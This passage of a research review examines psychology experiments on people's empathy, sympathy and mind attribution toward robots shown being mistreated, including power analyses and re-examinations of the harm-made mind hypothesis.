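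The four experiments didn't ask about legal rights, and the list of facts about Corion was barely a story. Real footage can also affect attitudes. *I saw it on YouTube* (Küster and colleagues) studied how 160 people responded to online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Unexpectedly human-like abilities seemed to do more than appearance to make people see a mind in a robot, but appearance may have done more to make them feel compassion for it and want to protect it. A film-maker controls both, so when a film has an effect, it is hard to know which of them caused it.

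### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment with two groups of equal size needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the difference the researchers hope to detect, measured in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

With a difference of 0.5, the average person in the film group would score higher than about 69% of the control group. Detecting that difference requires 15.7 / 0.5², or about 63 people per group (64 with a small correction). With a difference of 0.2, the average viewer would score higher than only 58% of the control group, and detecting it requires about 394 people per group. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so an effect two and a half times smaller requires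 about six times as many people.

Rearranging the same formula gives the smallest difference each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. Where the group sizes are unpublished, they are assumed to be equal in the table.

| Experiment | Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara and Appel | Story or leaflet | about 25 | 0.81 |
| Appel and colleagues | Robot film or control film | 29 and 27 | 0.76 |
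| Brandt | Shortest or longest clip | about 34 | 0.69 |
| Lima and colleagues | Non-human or human examples | 306 and 382 | 0.21 |
| Carpenter and Young | Film questions first or last | about 500 | 0.18 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, largest experiment | Sentient or not | 711 and 740 | 0.15 |

None of the experiments with actual fiction, listed at the top, could reliably detect even an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If *Robot and Frank* raised willingness to use a robot by 0.2 standard deviations, Appel and colleagues had only about an 11% chance of getting a significant result, so their null result on willingness is almost no evidence against a small effect.

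Small samples also inflate the effects that reach significance. With 25 people per group, a difference must exceed about half a standard deviation to be significant, so any significant effect in a study that size will look large. The reduction in eeriness that Mara and Appel found may well be real, but it's probably smaller than what they measured in the museum.

Experiments on moral concern for robots can be larger when the material is short. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) described a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans and asked people how wrong it would be to harm it, exploit it or let it die. The researchers aimed for 200 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of 0.28, and kept 519 after removing 81 who failed a comprehension check.

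Sessions in the *Robot and Frank* experiment lasted about two hours, so testing 394 people per group would take almost 1,600 hours of participants' time. Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured attitudes before the film as well as after it. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.8, adjusting for the first would reduce the number needed to about 142 per group. Researchers should ask the first questions several weeks before the film, among questions on other subjects, so that people don't arrive knowing that the study is about robots.

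## How people feel when they watch a robot being mistreated

A clip of someone mistreating a robot can last under a minute, so researchers can test hundreds of people much more easily with one than with a whole film. Most experiments with such clips measure what viewers feel. In a few, viewers also report what the robot seems to feel.

Two years before their survey of filmgoers, Riek and colleagues published an online experiment, *Empathizing with robots* (2009), in which 120 people watched humans mistreat four robots. Viewers empathised more with human-looking robots than with mechanical ones. Viewers' general level of empathy didn't predict how they responded to the robots.

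In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) showed participants 30-second film clips of people shouting at robots, pushing them or harassing them in other ways. The robots ranged from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. Participants said how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake.

Sympathy usually means feeling sorry for someone, while empathy means sharing what they feel. Quick discusses both in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022). In *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), Tolj, Neef and Bruno report Quick's criticism that researchers often measure sympathy and call it empathy. One of Quick's examples is Riek's question about feeling sorry. Most of the scales in these experiments measure sympathy at least in part, whatever they are called.

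### Human likeness and everything else in a clip

Riek's android clip may have come from a drama, where convincing adult androids are much easier to find than in real life. If it did, and the vacuum cleaner clip was the kind anyone can film at home, the android probably also had an actor, a script and perhaps sad music, any of which might have made viewers feel sorrier for it. Four clips are too few to separate the effect of human likeness from the effects of everything else that varies between them.

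In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić, 2024), 220 people watched a robot get steadily worse at a shopping task while it told a funny, sad or neutral story about itself. The task was the same in all three versions, but the sad story affected both how much empathy people felt and how willing they were to help.

The type of cruelty often varies too. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), 201 people each saw one of three 35-second videos. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people laughed as they kicked and shoved a two-legged robot or a humanoid. If viewers felt sorrier for one robot than another, the reason might be the robot's shape, but it might also be the laughter or that dismemberment is worse than a shove.

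Studies with other robots suggest that people's pity doesn't depend mainly on how human a robot looks. In a doctoral experiment, Menne showed people videos of Pleo (a toy dinosaur), Reeti (a robot with some human features) and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. When someone mistreated the robots, viewers pitied Pleo most and the Roomba least. They also reacted more strongly to robots that expressed emotion. Tolj and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Mattiassi and colleagues, in which people felt most for a cat, moderately for human-like and animal-like robots, and little or nothing for machine-like robots, a smartphone and a Rubik's cube. Mattiassi and colleagues thought that people were responding to apparent vulnerability. A film-maker who wants the audience to pity a robot may therefore do better with a small, whimpering one than with one that could pass for a person.

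Human likeness may also matter less when nobody gets hurt. Schömbs and colleagues had 180 people follow a robot's instructions in an online task. Half worked with Pepper, a humanoid, and half with an industrial arm. Some read that the robot was called Charlie and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends, and others read about its sensors and joints. Neither the robot's body nor its description significantly affected people's empathy or whether they signed a petition or guestbook for it. With 90 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations, so a smaller effect is still possible.

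Riek's null result for general empathy has a similar limit. A study of 120 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, and could easily miss a weaker one. But if the link is weak, general empathy probably can't explain much of the survey correlation between science fiction and warmth towards robots, because a confounder has to be related to both.

### Torturing a toy dinosaur

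In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013) used only one robot, the dinosaur Pleo, so that differences between robots could not affect the results. Their 40 participants watched one video of a person treating Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. After the torture video, participants reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones and concern for the robot. They also showed more physiological arousal during that video.

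The arousal result is less open to demand effects than a questionnaire, because people would struggle to adjust their pulse or sweating to suit the researchers. However, arousal doesn't show which emotion someone feels. Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* that Pleo made crying and choking noises during the abuse, and purred and babbled when someone was nice to it. Crying and choking are unpleasant to hear from any source, so playing the same noises over footage of an untouched robot would show how much of the reaction came from the sound.

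Some participants had spent ten minutes with Pleo before watching the videos, and this made no difference. That is a little surprising if stories work by letting audiences get to know a robot. But if the groups were equal, each had only 20 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Ten minutes with a toy is also much less exposure than a season of *Star Trek*, and these participants had no plot to make them care what happened next.

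A follow-up study, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, 2014), used brain scans to compare 14 participants' reactions to a person, the robot and an inanimate object. According to *Humans feel empathy for robots*, a summary on the science news site Phys.org, videos of affection towards the person and towards the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, brain areas involved in emotion. When the videos showed abuse, the scans suggested that participants felt more concern for the person than for the robot.

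The difference in reactions to the abuse videos is more informative than the similarity in reactions to the affectionate ones, because a study of 14 people could have missed a moderate difference. Even when each person's own reactions are compared, the smallest difference that a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.8 standard deviations. Konijn and Hoorn (2020) make the same objection in *Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness*, and add that the videos showed the person from behind, so viewers couldn't see a suffering face. Seeing one might have widened the gap between reactions to the person and to the robot. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* notes that there is no established method for such brain studies, so comparing this result with others doesn't help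 much.

### Pain on a face

In an experiment focused on faces, Konijn and Hoorn randomly assigned 265 people to watch a one-minute clip of an actress, a robot called Alice with a flexible rubbery face, or Nao, a robot whose face doesn't move. In the clip, someone either caressed, hugged and massaged the figure or strangled, suffocated and slapped it. Viewers rated their own emotions, their empathy, and how far they agreed with statements such as "X was in pain" and "X suffered".

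| Figure in the clip | Increase in viewers' negative feelings with mistreatment (standard deviations) | Negative feelings attributed to the mistreated figure (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Actress | 1.07 | 4.50 |
| Alice (flexible face) | 0.50 | 3.99 |
| Nao (static face) | 0.39 (not significant) | 3.67 |

The order is what we would expect if facial expression matters. But Konijn and Hoorn acknowledge that Alice also looks more like a person than Nao does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facial movement. The gap between the two robots in attributed feelings was only just significant (p = 0.049), and viewers' empathy for the two didn't differ significantly. Empathy for the mistreated actress was about 0.7 points higher than for either robot on a five-point scale. A cleaner experiment would use Alice twice, once with its face motors switched off.

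### Feeling sorrier and liking less

*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) tested whether people like a robot more once they feel sorry for it, using footage of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the first experiment, 559 Americans watched one of two 50-second videos. In the harmful one, a man kept knocking a box away with a hockey stick as Atlas tried to pick it up, and eventually pushed Atlas to the floor. In the neutral one, Atlas put boxes on a shelf and walked about.

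Viewers rated how "empathic", "softhearted" and "compassionate" they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.45 after the harmful video and 2.35 after the neutral one, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Liking differed much less (3.84 against 3.70). A second experiment with 396 people used longer videos with a narrator. Harm raised empathy again, from 2.23 to 2.55, but liking was slightly, though not significantly, lower after the harmful video (3.42 against 3.56).

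The results make more sense as two paths that pull in opposite directions:

- harm → more empathy → more liking
- harm → something other than empathy → less liking

Grundke and colleagues published the group averages and the size of the path through empathy, and simple arithmetic gives approximate values for the rest.

| Points on five-point scales | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of harm on empathy | +1.10 | +0.32 |
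| Extra liking that goes with each point of empathy | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Effect of harm on liking through empathy | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Remaining effect of harm on liking | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Total effect of harm on liking | +0.14 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The harmful video produced more empathy in the first experiment than in the second. In both, each point of empathy went with about the same amount of extra liking, and the remaining negative effect of harm was the same size. The extra liking that went with empathy outweighed this negative effect in the first experiment but not in the second, which is why the results in the bottom row look contradictory.

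It is unclear why the second video produced so much less empathy. Its neutral version also included a man pushing a box with a stick, which may have narrowed the contrast. A separate group of 423 people rated how much the robot in these videos was harmed. The harmful version averaged only 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the average viewer didn't quite agree that Atlas had been harmed.

Grundke and colleagues suggest that the negative path reflects how competent the robot seems. People expect machines to do their jobs, and a robot that a man with a hockey stick can defeat seems incompetent. This explanation is plausible, especially for the first experiment, in which Atlas managed its boxes in the neutral video and failed in the harmful one. Researchers could test it by adding a video in which Atlas drops the box without human interference. If viewers liked that robot less too, the failure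 itself would explain their reaction.

But the negative path could be partly an illusion. As in the *Robot and Frank* experiment, the researchers randomised only the first step, and people who already like robots probably feel more compassion for them. If so, empathy raises liking by less than the estimated 0.36 points. If its true effect in the first experiment were 0.13 points, the path through empathy would account for the whole total effect of +0.14, leaving no negative path. This explanation wouldn't work for the second experiment, where the total effect was negative, though that negative total could be due to chance.

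Cruelty to a robot reliably makes viewers feel for it but may do little to make them like it. A story, unlike a 50-second clip, can also give viewers reasons to like the robot by showing it being brave, funny or good at its job before anyone knocks it over.

### What people write under the videos

Tolj and colleagues analysed 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people abusing humanoid, dog-like and delivery robots. Unlike participants in experiments, who know they are being studied, the commenters wrote without being asked. Nearly half the comments came from a single Boston Dynamics video of the robot Atlas and a man with a hockey stick. Six computer models classified each comment as positive, neutral or negative, but all six gave the same label to only 27,427 comments.

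Negative comments were the most common in that subset, and many expressed sympathy for the robots. Viewers told people to "stop bullying" them and wrote "poor Austin" 224 times about a delivery robot with a human name. Sentiment was only very weakly associated with the type of robot. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on which models had to agree. This is further evidence against a simple rule that more human-looking robots get more sympathy, although the delivery robots' names and LED eyes may have attracted some.

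Tolj and colleagues conclude that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' well-being. That seems too strong, because the instructions to three of the models defined "negative" to include predictions that robots would remember the abuse and take revenge, as well as pity and anger at the abuse. Someone who predicts revenge may not be worried about the robots. The subset on which all six models agreed avoids this problem because its negative comments contained no science fiction references, but it leaves out almost three quarters of the comments, and probably most of the sarcastic ones. Among the 57,766 comments on which the three simpler models agreed, "poor robot" appeared 560 times in negative comments, or about once per hundred comments in that set.

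The comments are also some of the best evidence that science fiction is on people's minds when they see a real robot being abused. The three simpler models found 365 mentions of Skynet among neutral comments about humanoids. Viewers of the dog-like robots often mentioned *Black Mirror*, which has an episode about a murderous robot dog. Viewers who bring up fiction therefore often choose stories about hostile robots, much as the students in Budapest did when they imagined bad futures. But we can't tell from the comments whether fiction made anyone more or less sympathetic. A viewer who mentions Skynet might have felt nothing for Atlas anyway, or might be joking to hide their discomfort.

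### Feeling for a robot without believing that it feels

The distress people feel when they watch a robot being mistreated is poor evidence that they think robots can suffer. People also weep for Anna Karenina, even though they know Tolstoy made her up. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, and the comparison holds however the paradox is resolved.

In Konijn and Hoorn's study, viewers gave an actress shown being strangled 4.50 out of 5 for pain, fear and other negative feelings. Presumably few of them thought that researchers had really strangled a woman for a psychology experiment. They were describing what the clip portrayed, as one might say that Hamlet was unhappy. The robots' scores of 3.99 and 3.67 may also describe what was portrayed, so agreement that "X suffered" can't be taken as a sincere opinion about machines.

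Grundke and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They told some participants that Atlas was a simple tool without complex mental capacities and others that it could think and feel. The first experiment excluded people who couldn't remember which description they had read. Among the remaining participants who were told Atlas was only a tool, harm still raised average empathy from 2.39 to 3.34. The increase was somewhat larger for the thinking, feeling Atlas, from 2.31 to 3.54, but not significantly so. Participants may have remembered the tool description without believing it, but in the second experiment the separate group of raters gave the tool version only 2.03 out of 7 for mind, and harm raised empathy for that version too.

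People can feel that one robot deserves more compassion than another even when they think it has less of a mind. In the YouTube experiment by Küster and colleagues, as Tolj and colleagues summarise it, people thought an animal-like robot that could open a door was more conscious than a humanoid, but that the humanoid deserved more compassion.

Viewers may also be upset for reasons other than the robot's feelings. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people who watched videos of robot abuse often described disgust or shame at the humans. One imagined "a small child being bullied", and others compared a humanoid to a defenceless animal. Those viewers may have been reacting to cruelty itself, or to what the scene reminded them of. Waste could also upset people. One of the YouTube videos shows an internet celebrity and friends kicking what its title calls a $70,000 robot, and a viewer could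 be bothered only by the owner's loss.

Menne retells a story about a US Army test of a robot that was modelled on a stick insect and cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane. He clearly felt something, but he might well have dismissed the idea that the robot did too.

Beliefs about robots can also matter. In Grundke and colleagues' second experiment, describing Atlas as able to think and feel raised empathy by 0.63 points, about twice as much as showing it come to harm, but the description made no difference in their first experiment. For some people, belief seems to be decisive. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) asked people about scenes in which customers and robots were polite or rude to each other.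 Most felt some empathy for the robots, but one participant explained that a customer's rudeness didn't matter because robots don't have feelings.

Feeling may also lead to belief. Konijn and Hoorn propose that the brain processes a suffering face through a fast emotional route and a slower reflective one. While the emotion lasts, the thought that "it is just a robot" fades into the background, and the viewer reasons, "because I feel, I believe it's real". Later the viewer may reconsider, as people do after jumping at a horror film. The experiment didn't test this sequence, because viewers answered only once. Researchers could begin to test it by asking half the viewers straight after the clip and the other half the next day. If the second group attributed much less pain to the robot, a film's effect on people's beliefs about robots might be short-lived.

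People can also feel guilty about mistreating a robot even when they know it feels nothing. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University, ran experiments in which some people watched videos of robots and others had to shake one. Wieringa explains in heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?* that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly when it can simulate emotional pain.

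Some philosophers do not consider empathy for robots a mistake. Schmetkamp (2020) argues that even if robots have no emotions or beliefs, people can take up their perspective as they do with fictional characters, who have no real minds either. The 2025 review *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* recalls the worldwide shock at the destruction of the robot hitchBOT and asks whether empathy for robots makes sense. It also raises the possibility that interacting with robots could strengthen people's empathy for each other, which would be a reason to encourage empathy for robots even if they never have feelings of their own.

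Quick goes further and argues that to empathise or sympathise with a robot is to engage with it as an "experiencing Other", and that anything people engage with in this way is owed at least minimal moral consideration. If that is right, people who feel for a robot are already some way towards giving it moral consideration, even if they haven't concluded that it is conscious. But readers engage with Anna Karenina in much the same way, and few would say that they owe her anything. A defender could reply that a robot, unlike Anna, is physically present and can be kicked, though this is also true of a teddy bear.

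## Whether seeing a robot harmed makes people attribute a mind to it

*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) proposed that people attribute more mind to an entity when they see someone deliberately harm it. This reverses the order people usually assume, in which something must be able to feel before hurting it can be wrong. If the hypothesis is true, a film could make a robot seem to have a mind just by having a character torture it, without any other evidence that it can feel.

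### How harm could make a mind

The hypothesis builds on a theory of moral judgement set out by Gray, Young and Waytz (2012). They argue that people understand every moral wrong through a template with two roles, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers. On this theory, someone who watches a person torture a robot goes through these steps:

1. They see a person deliberately do something that looks cruel.
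2. The cruelty brings the template to mind, with the torturer as the agent.
3. The template also needs a patient, and the robot is the obvious candidate.
4. They therefore credit the robot with the capacity to suffer, and above all to feel pain.
5. Having granted it pain, they more readily grant it other mental capacities.

Psychologists call this process dyadic completion, because the observer completes a pair (a dyad) by supplying the missing sufferer.

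In one of Ward and colleagues' experiments, participants read about George, a "highly complex social robot" that could detect and show several emotions. Some read that a scientist, Dr Richardson, often stabbed a scalpel into George's sensors out of envy of the robot's creator. Others read that Dr Richardson often oiled George's circuits. Those who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain and attributed more mind to the robot overall. The researchers found similar effects for a corpse and for a patient in a vegetative state whose nurse deliberately unplugged the food supply.

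According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, harm even raised ratings of capacities such as hunger, self-control and planning. This seems to be good support for step 5, because being stabbed is no evidence that a robot gets hungry. But the ratings may also have risen because people tend to answer similar questions similarly, so someone who has just given George a higher score for pain may raise the other scores to match.

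Research on dehumanisation suggests the opposite, that people will attribute less mind to a victim. Denying that a victim has much of a mind makes the harm easier to accept, and many people deny that the animals they eat have minds. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) describes an experiment on willingness to help after natural disasters, in which Italian participants tended to deny agency to Haitians and experience to Japanese people. In both cases, this went with less empathy and less willingness to help. People already regard robots as less than human, so seeing a robot treated cruelly could lead them to attribute even less mind to it.

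Ward and colleagues also found that people who read that Sharon, a conscious human adult, had been physically abused by her boss attributed less mind to her than people who read that the boss behaved normally. The researchers concluded that harm adds mind to entities with little or none and removes it from those that clearly have one. This makes the hypothesis harder to apply to fiction. Viewers who have followed the android Data for a whole season may think of him more as they think of Sharon than as they think of George, so a scene of cruelty could lead them to attribute less mind to him.

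### Burned faces, tasers and flowers

*Avatars in Pain* (2018) offers some support for the hypothesis. Swiderska and Küster showed people still pictures of faces they had altered to look robotic, and people attributed more mind to the faces with visible injuries. Perceived pain and empathy both seemed to explain the increase.

For their later experiment, Küster and Swiderska created pictures of either a human or a robotic face, both with the same neutral expression. In half the pictures, the face had a burn on one side. Each picture also showed a hand that either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. Each of the 253 participants saw one picture and rated the figure's capacity for feelings and consciousness from 1 to 7.

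| Picture | Mind attributed with a burn | Mind attributed without a burn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, taser | 4.42 | 4.19 | 0.23 |
| Human, flower | 5.37 | 4.05 | 1.32 |
| Robot, taser | 2.28 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| Robot, flower | 2.42 | 2.26 | 0.16 |

Averaged over all the pictures, the burn raised mind attribution (p = 0.01), and Küster and Swiderska conclude that the harm-made mind effect appeared for both kinds of face. But much of the difference comes from people who saw someone offering a flower to a burned human. For the robot alone, the burn added about 0.22 points, or 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with roughly 63 people in each group. The researchers found no significant evidence that the burn mattered more for humans than for robots (p = 0.139), but that doesn't show that it mattered for robots.

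The human results also conflict with the story of Sharon, since participants attributed more mind to the injured human. One possible reason, which Küster and Swiderska acknowledge, is that participants took the computer-generated human for another artificial figure.

As the hypothesis predicts, the burn raised ratings of pain and empathy, and it no longer had a significant effect on mind attribution when these ratings were held fixed. However, the links between pain, empathy and mind attribution are only correlations, as were the later steps in the *Robot and Frank* experiment.

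Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference to mind attribution (p = 0.113). The hypothesis could still be true, because a robot given a flower is also the recipient of a moral act, so the template could apply to both pictures. A picture without a hand would have shown whether either gesture increased mind attribution.

A simpler explanation is that burns look painful. The pictures didn't show who had caused the injury, and a person offering a flower seems unlikely to have caused it, so participants may have inferred pain from the wound without thinking about a wrongdoer. Küster and Swiderska used the same base skin textures for both faces, which may have made the robot's burn look like injured flesh. A dented metal panel might have had less effect.

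The taser did raise scores on a dehumanisation scale, from about 4.1 to 5.1 out of 7 for the robot. The scale includes items about treating the figure as an object or a means to an end, so some participants may have been describing how the person with the taser treated the robot rather than how they themselves saw it.

### Real robots and a hockey stick

The main contrary evidence comes from the YouTube experiment by Küster and colleagues, in which 160 people each watched one of five videos of real robots. The dog-like Spot and the humanoid Atlas each appeared in two videos, one demonstrating the robot's abilities and one in which a person harmed it while it attempted a task, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth video showed an unharmed Roomba, so the researchers left it out when testing the effect of harm.

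The hypothesis was that seeing a robot harmed would raise ratings of its pain, experience, agency and consciousness, especially for Atlas. Harm had no significant overall effect on the four measures (p = 0.649). Contrary to the hypothesis, viewers rated Spot as more conscious when nobody was hurting it (p = 0.006).

The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Küster and colleagues planned to compare 172 people across the four videos of Spot and Atlas, but their published statistics imply that the comparison included only about 129. A note in the paper gives 40 people per condition, but that would have left nobody to watch the Roomba. With about 129 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. If harm raised perceived pain by 0.25 standard deviations, a simple comparison would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting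 it.

Another difference between the clips might explain why Spot seemed less conscious when harmed, which a small sample does not. Spot opens a door in both videos, which Küster and colleagues consider unexpectedly human-like behaviour. In the harm video, a man with a hockey stick interferes as Spot does this, which may have made the robot look less capable. The comparison may therefore mix harm with a difference in apparent ability, as in the experiments by Grundke and colleagues on liking. The effect of harm would have been much clearer if Spot had opened the door without interference in both videos and someone had hit it afterwards in only one.

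### Protection without consciousness

Küster and colleagues also measured moral patiency by asking participants whether the robots deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. The harmed Atlas scored higher than the unharmed Atlas (p = 0.002) and the harmed Spot (p = 0.006). The researchers suggest that people may want to protect a robot without believing it is conscious. They see this as support for co-author David Gunkel's view that moral status depends on an entity's social relationships.

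Comparing the harmed and unharmed Atlas gives little support for this idea. The published test statistics imply that the harmed Atlas also scored about half a point higher on consciousness. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.224), but with only about 32 people per video, it could still be real. People may have wanted to protect the harmed Atlas partly because it seemed a little more conscious.

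The comparisons between Spot and Atlas are more convincing. When neither robot was harmed, people rated Spot roughly a point and a half higher on consciousness but didn't think it deserved significantly more protection. When both were harmed, people rated them about equally conscious but were more protective of Atlas. Something other than perceived consciousness must have influenced these judgements, and Atlas's human shape is a plausible explanation.

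Viewers may also have found the question about protection more pressing after watching someone attack the robot, since few people have a reason to think about whether Atlas needs protecting when no one is attacking it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because harm didn't significantly change how much protection people thought Spot deserved (p = 0.623).

If the researchers are right, a film scene showing cruelty to a robot could lead people to give it more moral consideration without changing how much mind they attribute to it.

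### George again

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment about George with much larger samples. They published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The first experiment, with 429 people, used Ward and colleagues' paragraphs about the stabbing and the oiling word for word.

In the second study, which had 677 participants, the researchers changed the motive for the harm. In the original story, Dr Richardson envies George's creator, so readers could see the creator as the real victim and complete the template without attributing a mind to George. In the new version, Dr Richardson is the creator, stabs George out of boredom with the robot's upkeep, and knows that this is harmful.

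In both experiments, reading about the stabbing made people rate George as slightly more capable of feeling pain, but the average ratings stayed well below the midpoint of the scale. Mostly, it made people less inclined to *strongly* disagree that George could feel pain. It had almost no effect on how much of a mind they attributed to George overall, which the researchers measured with 18 other capacities.

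| Effect of harm, in points on seven-point scales | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On perceived pain | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| On overall mind, through perceived pain | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| On overall mind, by other routes | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| On overall mind, in total | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Low statistical power is not a good explanation for the total effects. In both experiments, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the total effect was +0.15 points. That is about 0.14 standard deviations, well below 0.38, the smallest effect that Wieringa and colleagues found in Ward's paper.

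Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people humanise and dehumanise George at the same time. People may automatically feel that the robot is suffering, then justify the harm by telling themselves that it has no mind. Earlier research offers some support for the automatic reaction, since people see more victims in seemingly harmless wrongs when they have to answer quickly. But it is unclear why readers would want to justify what Dr Richardson did, since most thought it was wrong and could simply blame the scientist.

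The negative route may also be a product of the analysis. Suppose Carla and Dan both give George 3 out of 7 for pain. Carla read about the oiling and chose 3 because she is fairly open to robot minds. Dan is more sceptical and would have chosen 2 if he hadn't read about the stabbing. His scepticism also leads him to give George lower scores than Carla does for joy, fear and hunger. An analysis that holds pain ratings fixed compares people like Carla with people like Dan, so harm appears to reduce mind attribution even if it never lowered anyone's rating.

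This explanation also fits the results. If harm raised pain ratings and affected nothing else, the negative route would exactly cancel the positive one, giving −0.13 and −0.20. The actual figures were −0.18 and −0.21. The experiments give little reason to prefer genuine dehumanisation, which could produce the same pattern, to the simpler explanation that people changed only their answers about pain.

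Wieringa and colleagues also varied whether George could detect and show emotions. They expected harm to have a stronger effect when George was emotional, but found no good evidence that it did. Describing George as emotional had a much larger effect than the stabbing. It raised pain ratings by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, and overall mind ratings by about 1.3 and 1.4. A film-maker who wants the audience to see a mind in a robot might therefore do better to have it show joy and fear than to have someone attack it.

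### Helping a robot

If seeing cruelty makes people think the victim can suffer, seeing kindness should make them think the recipient can feel pleasure. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) tested this in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* with 129 people in Japan, recruited from their own acquaintances and those of their research assistants. Participants imagined that a relative's housework robot, HK-12, had broken down and was moving its arms meaninglessly. In some versions of the story, either the participant or the relative repaired it with a screwdriver. In the others, one of them just moved it to the next room.

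People who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than people who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). They also agreed more strongly that it had moral rights, such as a right to protection from harm (p = 0.039), and were more reluctant to throw it away. But when the relative did the repair, there was no significant effect on how capable of pleasure people thought HK-12 was (p = 0.872) or how strongly they agreed that it had moral rights (p = 0.730).

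Participants probably didn't rate the robot as more capable of pleasure just because it worked again, since the relative's repair should then have had an effect too. The wording of the story is a more serious problem. Participants who repaired the robot read that they "worried about HK-12", which told them they already cared about it, while those who moved it read nothing about their feelings. The result for the wider set of capacities that make up experience was also weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

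Film audiences are observers, and the repair did not affect observers. Video games may be different because they let players act.

Oiling a robot's circuits is a kind of help, so the findings raise the possibility that participants attributed more mind to the unharmed George too, which would make the effect of harm look smaller. Wieringa and colleagues consider this unlikely because their participants were also observers. They still recommend adding a version in which the scientist does nothing to the robot.

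### Why the results differ

The table gives the effects of harm on judgements of robots, in standard deviations where the published figures allow it. Wieringa and colleagues' index of mind included agency, but Küster and Swiderska's didn't.

| Experiment | Material | Apparent reason for the harm | Effect on perceived pain | Effect on overall mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Short text | Envy of the robot's creator | Higher | Higher |
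| Wieringa and colleagues, experiment 1 | Same text about the harm | Same | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Wieringa and colleagues, experiment 2 | Revised text | Boredom with the robot's upkeep | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Küster and Swiderska, robot face only | Still picture | Unclear | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Küster and colleagues | Online videos | Testing the robot | Not reported separately | Not significant; Spot seemed less conscious |

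The results are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them. Harm seems to raise a robot's perceived capacity for pain by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, whether people read about the harm or see it in pictures. The YouTube experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size. The evidence that harm raises mind attribution more broadly is much weaker, because the two largest experiments found no such effect. Those two also stayed closest to the original story, so differences in the material can't easily explain why they didn't reproduce Ward and colleagues' result.

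Differences in the material could still matter for the videos. Readers of a story can be told that a robot has been harmed, while viewers of a video have to judge for themselves. Boston Dynamics made its videos to show how well the robots keep their balance, and a robot that recovers from a shove may not seem harmed. When Grundke and colleagues showed people similar footage of Atlas, the average viewer didn't quite agree that the robot had been harmed. In a still picture, a burn stays visible, and viewers see nothing else that the robot can do. Videos show far more of a robot's abilities, so an accidental difference between two clips, such as how easily Spot opens the door, can outweigh the effect of harm.

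The apparent purpose of the harm may matter even more. A scientist who stabs a robot out of envy is obviously malicious, while an engineer who shoves one to test its balance is doing a job. Viewers of the YouTube videos rated the treatment of Spot close to the midpoint between right and wrong, and the treatment of Atlas as only mildly wrong. If people don't see an act as wrong, they have no reason to look for a victim, so the hypothesis would predict little effect. Malice doesn't seem to be enough, though, since George's overall mind ratings didn't rise even though Dr Richardson was clearly malicious.

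More recent work on robot abuse doesn't settle the matter. Every participant in *Whether We Care, How We Reason* watched someone mistreat a robot, so the results can't show what effect the mistreatment had. The researchers concluded that a robot's human likeness affects whether people give it moral consideration, while people's moral values affect how they reason about the robot. Adding a video of each robot walking about undisturbed would have let the experiment also test whether seeing a robot harmed makes people attribute a mind to it.

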